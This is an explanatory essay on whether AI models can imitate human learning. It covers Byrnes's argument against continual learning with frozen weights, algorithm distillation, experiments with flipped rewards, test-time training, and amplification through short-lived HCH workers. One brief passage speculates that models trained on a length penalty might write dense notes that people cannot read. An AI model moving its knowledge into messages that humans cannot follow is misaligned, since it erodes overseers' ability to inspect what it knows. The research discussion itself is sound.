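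They made three changes. They gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers, so it no longer had to learn which positions were close together. They added noise to the positions it saw in training, which made its small errors less likely to build up over a long prediction. They also varied how many past positions it could use. With a long history, the network learned to fit an ellipse to the planet's path and continue the curve, much as Kepler had described orbits before Newton, but with a very short one it developed an internal representation of gravitational force.

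Two past positions are enough for a Newtonian prediction. If r(t) is the planet's position relative to the sun and Δt is a short interval, then

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM (Δt)² r(t)/‖r(t)‖³

where G is the gravitational constant and M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last pulls it towards the sun. In the units of the experiment, GM is 1 and Δt is 0.2, so at a distance of 1 the pull changes the next position by 0.04. An ellipse, by contrast, has a size, an elongation and a direction, and a longer stretch of the path makes it easier to estimate all three. The short history made curve-fitting harder and left the force as the better way to predict.

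This supports Christiano's view that the prior matters as well as the data. Networks trained on the same kind of orbits can predict well and still learn very different things, and that difference may determine whether they can answer new questions about force. It also gives some reason for optimism about human priors, because a person who had never heard of Newton might find it plausible that a planet's next movement depends only on where it is and how it is moving now, and could say so in a sentence.

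However, Liu and colleagues tried short histories because they knew the form of Newton's equation, and they also knew which quantity to look for inside the network. Flint's astronomers would know neither. They could judge simple assumptions by their plausibility and by how well the resulting networks predicted, but Kepler's ellipses would pass both tests. For protein folding or software maintenance, there may be no short law, in which case even the most accurate readable Z may leave out much of what the weights contain.

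## Experts who learn while they work, and whether a model can imitate them

An amplified system could include a person who practises for months. Suppose the code reviewer joins a company whose software is new to her. She judges programs every day and sees which ones later break. She judges 700 of 1,000 programs correctly in her first month and 900 of 1,000 in her sixth. She keeps notes, but a newcomer who reads them judges far fewer than 900 correctly, because most of what she gained is in her brain. Harth's powerful cognitive primitives come from this kind of practice.

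If X trains on her verdicts from the sixth month, it can also reach 900. Then the company switches to another programming language. The reviewer does badly at first but is good again after some months. X keeps applying what it knows about the old language until someone trains it on new verdicts, because it copied what she knew in the sixth month and not how she learned it.

### A snapshot of a learner

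Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also studies the brain, argued in 2026 that imitation can't, in practice, copy the learning itself. He was writing about continual learning, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. *Teaching AI to learn*, a news article in Transformer, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called its absence from language models a "huge huge problem", and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed.

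Byrnes's central examples of continual learning are AlphaZero, the human brain and the deep Q-network, a program from 2013 that learned to play Atari video games. Each has a way of choosing the next action and a rule for permanently changing its own adjustable numbers so that later actions are better. Such a system can start from random numbers and become an expert, and it can discover strategies that nobody has shown it. His argument runs as follows:

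1. A transformer watches a deep Q-network learn the game Breakout over a million steps and trains to predict each next move. The designers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play.
2. The Q-network would have gone on changing its weights. The transformer can't change its own, so it has to reproduce the effect of those changes in its activations alone.
3. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could search all possible programs, find the Q-network's learning rule and run it. Training a transformer searches only among the things a transformer can compute with fixed weights. More data brings it to the closest match in that set, and Byrnes expects even the closest match to be poor, because millions of updates build on one another.
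4. The only practical way to find out where those updates lead is to carry them out. Anyone who does so is running the learning algorithm and has stopped imitating it.

Byrnes accepts that a language model can imitate an ordinary man, Joe, both as he is today and as he would be after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. He denies that it can imitate the learning itself in a way that would extend to Joe spending years on a field no one has written about. He also thinks no system of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of the world expert she could become after 20 years in a field. He doubts that a model could read a textbook in its context window (the text it can take into account at one time) and then criticise and extend a science that was entirely missing from its training data.

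This is close to the objection from tacit knowledge. A model that relies on its own notes is like a worker who relies on messages from earlier workers.

### Learning without changing the weights

Byrnes grants that a network can imitate a few steps of learning with its weights fixed. Von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022 how this can work. Take some examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a model that predicts y as w · x, with w starting at zero. One step of gradient descent on the squared error gives

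w = η Σ yᵢ xᵢ

so the prediction for a new input x is

w · x = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

An attention layer is the part of a transformer that relates each item in the context to the others. A simplified version can compute this second sum directly by adding up the earlier answers, weighting each by how similar its input is to x. The layer therefore gives the same prediction as a model that has taken one training step, even though the network's weights have not changed.

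For example, suppose the context contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and η is 0.1. After one step, w is 1 and the prediction for x = 3 is 3, although the right answer is 6. A second step raises the prediction to 4.5, and a third raises it to 5.25. More layers can carry out more steps, but the network's depth limits them to far fewer than a million.

One commenter used this limit to amend Byrnes's argument, saying that the obstacle is the transformer, not imitation. The commenter suggested that a network with a recurrent state, which it updates as it reads, might learn a rule from short histories and keep applying it over long ones. Byrnes agreed that a state of a billion numbers could in principle hold the weights of another network, but he doubted that training would ever find such an arrangement or that running it would be practical.

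A transformer can also take more steps by writing out its reasoning, as in the multiplication experiments. But anything it works out in the last layers of one pass reaches the first layers of later passes only through the tokens it writes, and each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. If the reviewer's six months of practice changed her brain in ways she can't write down, a model that had to learn the same way would face a similar bottleneck.

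Another respondent proposed building the weight updates into the model. Designers would define a large family of learning algorithms and use imitation to find the one that best matches how a particular person learns. Byrnes agreed that this could work in principle, but asked why anyone would then need amplification, since a million copies of the imitated person, running at 100 times human speed, could do the work. The respondent answered that no human has lived for 1,000 years, so nobody knows how a faithful imitation should behave after that long, and that many shorter runs in parallel would achieve less. Designers of HCH must also decide how long each copy should think before it hands over to the next.

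A sceptic pointed out that ten years earlier the same argument might have seemed to rule out models that do eight hours of programming in unfamiliar code. Byrnes replied that this isn't learning, because someone who had read two billion lines of code (about a century of reading day and night) could do such tasks by recombining what she already knew. He may be right, but this reply makes his claim hard to test on tasks that resemble the training data. A better test is whether an imitator can go beyond everything its teacher did.

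### Training on histories of improvement

DeepMind had tried to teach a transformer to learn by showing it other programs as they learned. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained reinforcement learning programs on many separate tasks and saved everything that happened, from the first clumsy attempts to expert play. A transformer then trained to predict each action a from the history h before it and the current observation o, by minimising

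−Σ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ; θ)

The history contains observations, actions and rewards from several episodes (complete attempts at the task). The program in the history keeps getting better, so the transformer can predict the program's next action well only if it also predicts the improvement. The researchers then froze the transformer's weights and gave it new tasks, where its own actions and rewards filled the context.

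In Dark Room, the simplest of these environments with a map, the player stands on a grid of 9 × 9 squares and knows only its own position. It has 20 steps to find a hidden goal, which stays in the same place from one episode to the next. A harder environment, Dark Key-to-Door, hides a key and a door, so there are 81² = 6,561 possible tasks. The transformer was trained on fewer than 2,000 of them, but it still became nearly perfect on mostly unseen tasks with no change to its weights. A second transformer, trained only on expert play, failed to improve in most environments. The first transformer needed a context of two to four episodes to learn nearly as well as possible.

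The transformer also needed fewer attempts than the programs it had imitated, although those programs ended up slightly better. In one test, the researchers trained it on only every tenth episode of a history, so it learned to improve in bigger jumps.

*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper* offers a simpler explanation. The Dark Room tasks differ only in where the goal is, so a transformer could do well without any general ability to learn, by following the rule "if an earlier episode ended in reward, go to where it ended, and otherwise wander about". This also explains why expert play was poor training data. Every expert episode ends in reward, so the transformer never sees how to respond to failure.

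A derivation by Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, is compatible with this reading. Let M be the task and x the history so far. A perfect imitator chooses action a with probability

Σ P(M | x) P(a | x, M)

where the sum runs over the tasks in the training distribution. In effect, the imitator works out which task it is in and then does what its teacher would have done there. If 20 of the 81 squares in Dark Room have brought no reward, each of the other 61 has a probability of 1/61 of being the goal. One reward settles the matter. This is a useful ability, but nothing in the formula takes the imitator beyond its teacher.

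Byrnes suggested distinguishing the two explanations by cutting the histories off well before the teacher stopped improving, then checking whether the student went on to discover strategies that appear nowhere in its data. He compared the existing results to watching a friend take 20 tries to beat a video game boss and then beating it in two. The watcher has learned how to beat the boss, which is different from learning how to learn. One participant offered a counterexample, but withdrew it because the student had probably trained on the teacher's later and better play too. Another trained a small recurrent network on 50 steps of a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best, and reported that the network kept learning until step 100. This result goes beyond the training data, though the task requires little more than keeping a running average for each machine.

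Ma and colleagues developed the recurrent idea further. When their system's context fills up, a second network compresses it into a small set of numbers, which the system keeps and updates. In one test, the system tried slot machines 50 times, went through a series of meaningless steps, then tried the same machines again. It had trained with interruptions of 50 steps but still matched the original learning program after interruptions of 100 and 200, while an ordinary transformer with a long context became much worse. The compressed memory is unreadable, so the system carries experience forward without putting it into words. It still depended on its teacher, the program that had produced the histories. The researchers blamed that program's weakness for the system's limited score in Dark Key-to-Door.

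The choice of histories also matters when the reviewer changes programming languages. According to the survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a model trained only on tasks that stay the same may learn to keep relying on whatever worked before. Its training data would have to include histories of learners whose old habits stopped working.

Some researchers are more confident that networks can learn to learn. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers networks that were trained on rewards and then do well on significantly different tasks with their weights fixed. According to the paper, the only plausible explanation is that the network runs some reinforcement learning process internally as it reads the context. The strength of this inference depends on how different the tasks are, which is also what critics of algorithm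 distillation dispute.

### Flipped rewards

General-purpose language models may use their experience in yet another way. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) had models attempt a programming problem repeatedly, with earlier attempts and their scores in the context. The score was the share of tests the program passed. The models did better than they did without earlier attempts in the context. But they improved almost as much when the researchers reversed the scores, so that the worst attempts appeared to be the best, or removed the scores.

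The researchers then gave six models the same five earlier attempts and changed only the scores. In 213 of the 360 combinations of model and problem, the model did not improve over working without earlier attempts. In 133, the model improved but did at least as well with random or reversed scores. In only 14 did the improvement depend on true scores.

Kwon and colleagues also measured how often one model repeated itself. Without seeing any earlier attempts, it wrote a program that matched one of ten stored attempts 16.3% of the time. When it saw the ten attempts without scores, this rose to 34.3%. Matches to the worst attempt rose from 0.7% to 3.1%, and adding true scores lowered them only to 2.5%. Having a record of failures in its context made this model somewhat more likely to repeat them, which is what a programmer tries to avoid when she practises.

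All six models were small or medium-sized, and larger models may use the scores better. Programming exercises may also be a poor test of new learning, because models have already learned a lot about them. Even so, the experiment shows that a rising score over repeated attempts is weak evidence of learning from success and failure.

### Getting months of work into a model

A context window would also have to be very long to hold the reviewer's practice. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that 1 million tokens of screenshots cover at most half an hour of work at a computer, and 10 million cover about six hours. Six months of eight-hour working days come to roughly 1,000 hours, or about 1.7 billion tokens at that rate. If text and sound are enough, some 40 million tokens might hold several months of experience.

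*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a model's context and its weights as two memories with no path between them. The model loses what it learns in a conversation when the conversation ends. Distillation can provide a path from the context to the weights.

Test-time training makes the path much shorter. As the model reads, it takes a small gradient descent step on each stretch of text, changing some of its weights. In the version called TTT-E2E, the original training also optimizes the starting weights so that these updates will help. NVIDIA compares the aim to keeping the intuition from a first machine learning lecture after forgetting the words. It reported that the method kept improving with longer contexts and hoped that researchers might find a basic solution to long context in 2026. In February 2026, Sakana AI presented Doc-to-LoRA, in which a separate network reads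 a document and immediately produces a LoRA correction to the model's weights.

Byrnes's argument about frozen weights doesn't apply to these systems, and he expects whatever eventually achieves continual learning to update weights explicitly. He did not accept Sakana's method as an example, because he wants to see a system build up new ways of understanding over a long period. A commenter thought that much larger corrections might have enough capacity for this. The source of the lessons also matters. A model that learns to predict the text it reads will absorb what that text contains, whereas the reviewer improved by making judgments and finding out which were wrong.

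A less demanding option is to train models to keep better notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests scoring a model's notes by how much they help on later tasks, with a penalty for length. Some of those tasks would be unrelated to the notes, and the model should ignore the notes there. Its author had not yet tried this. The penalty might lead models to write dense notes that people find hard to read, so models could pass on some knowledge in messages that no human worker could have written.

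Byrnes would count a model that repeatedly trains on its own conclusions as a continual learner, but he doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts this way and get them into their weights. Someone objected that a new system had just done something similar in mathematics. Byrnes answered that the system relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, while human mathematicians made progress for centuries without one. Lean provides an automatic check on proofs, as the rules of Go do on who won AlphaGo Zero's games, so the example is weak evidence about subjects where no program can recognise a good answer.

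### Alchemists with a week to live

HCH avoids some of these difficulties because its workers are people, who do learn as they work. The question of how much they can learn before they hand over came up in a discussion of challenges to Christiano's idea of amplification from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI.

One commenter compared the workers to alchemists, who could pass on only a distilled version of their insights before they died. Thirty years of life already limited what an alchemist could think, and thirty minutes would limit a worker far more. But a week might be enough. A scientist who needs a day or two to absorb what others have found would have five days left to add to it, with the whole subject in her head. At eight hours a day, two days of reading takes 16 hours, which is the total working time of 32 workers who have half an hour each.

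Another participant feared that a week would have the same problem. In a difficult field, the scientist might spend all seven days catching up and then vanish, and her successor would do the same. This participant thought that creative work depends on a lot of knowledge that is hard to compress, such as which approaches have failed and how promising the others looked.

Christiano answered that no single worker needs to hold it all. If the theory is that the world satisfies conditions A and B, one worker can be responsible for A and another for B. Yudkowsky had once given calculus as an example of something short-lived workers could not share, but Christiano thought that anything people can formalise is easy to share, and that intuition is then only a faster way to reach the same results. He wasn't worried about the inefficiency, since X replaces most of the workers.

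Christiano took more seriously an argument he credited to Wei Dai. A person who learns a task through long practice may end up with a procedure that exists only in her brain and works only when she sees the whole problem. Workers who each see only a small piece can't use that procedure. Christiano accepted this, but thought it was acceptable for the system to lose what she had learned as long as it could relearn it from the same data. The important question for him was whether HCH would become arbitrarily capable even if its human had never practised the task.

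This is a good answer for facts about the world, which the workers can look up again. To reproduce the reviewer's skill, though, the workers have to reconstruct the effect of six months of practice through messages, if necessary by carrying out gradient descent by hand.

### What a new round inherits

Distillation might let short-lived workers build up a skill over many rounds, with X's weights storing what the workers cannot remember. This worked for the shortest-path task in 2018, where each improved guess gave the next round a better starting point. But distillation adds an improvement to the weights only after it has appeared in an answer from the amplified system.

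Practice doesn't always produce better answers along the way. A student may struggle with a branch of mathematics for 40 hours before she can solve any problem she couldn't solve at the start. If 160 workers each take one of her 15-minute sessions and start afresh, they may all stop before their answers improve. If so, X trains on the same answers as before and has no improvement to learn.

Suppose instead that every session raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. If distillation loses 0.3 points per round, Nguyen's condition fails and X gets worse. A worker who practises for 40 hours at the same rate gains 16 points, far more than the loss. Longer lives therefore help even when practice brings steady progress.

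They don't ensure that the gains add up. Suppose X matches the reviewer after her six months and is right about 900 programs. In the next round a new worker can consult X, but she starts her own practice without what X has learned. If she studies the same kind of programs for six months and learns the same things, she will also be right about 900, and consulting X will add nothing. To go further she has to concentrate on the programs that X gets wrong, and she needs something like the repair records to identify them. X could also practise on those records itself, but then the workers would contribute little to what it learned.

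Longer lives also make the training data take more work to collect. If each answer takes a worker one week, 10,000 answers take about 192 years of work. The 2018 method reduces this labour by training a model, H′, to take the worker's place. With 15-minute sessions, H′ mostly has to imitate what a person already knows. If the worker lives for a week and gets better at the subject every day, H′ also has to imitate her learning, and Byrnes thinks a network with fixed weights cannot do that.
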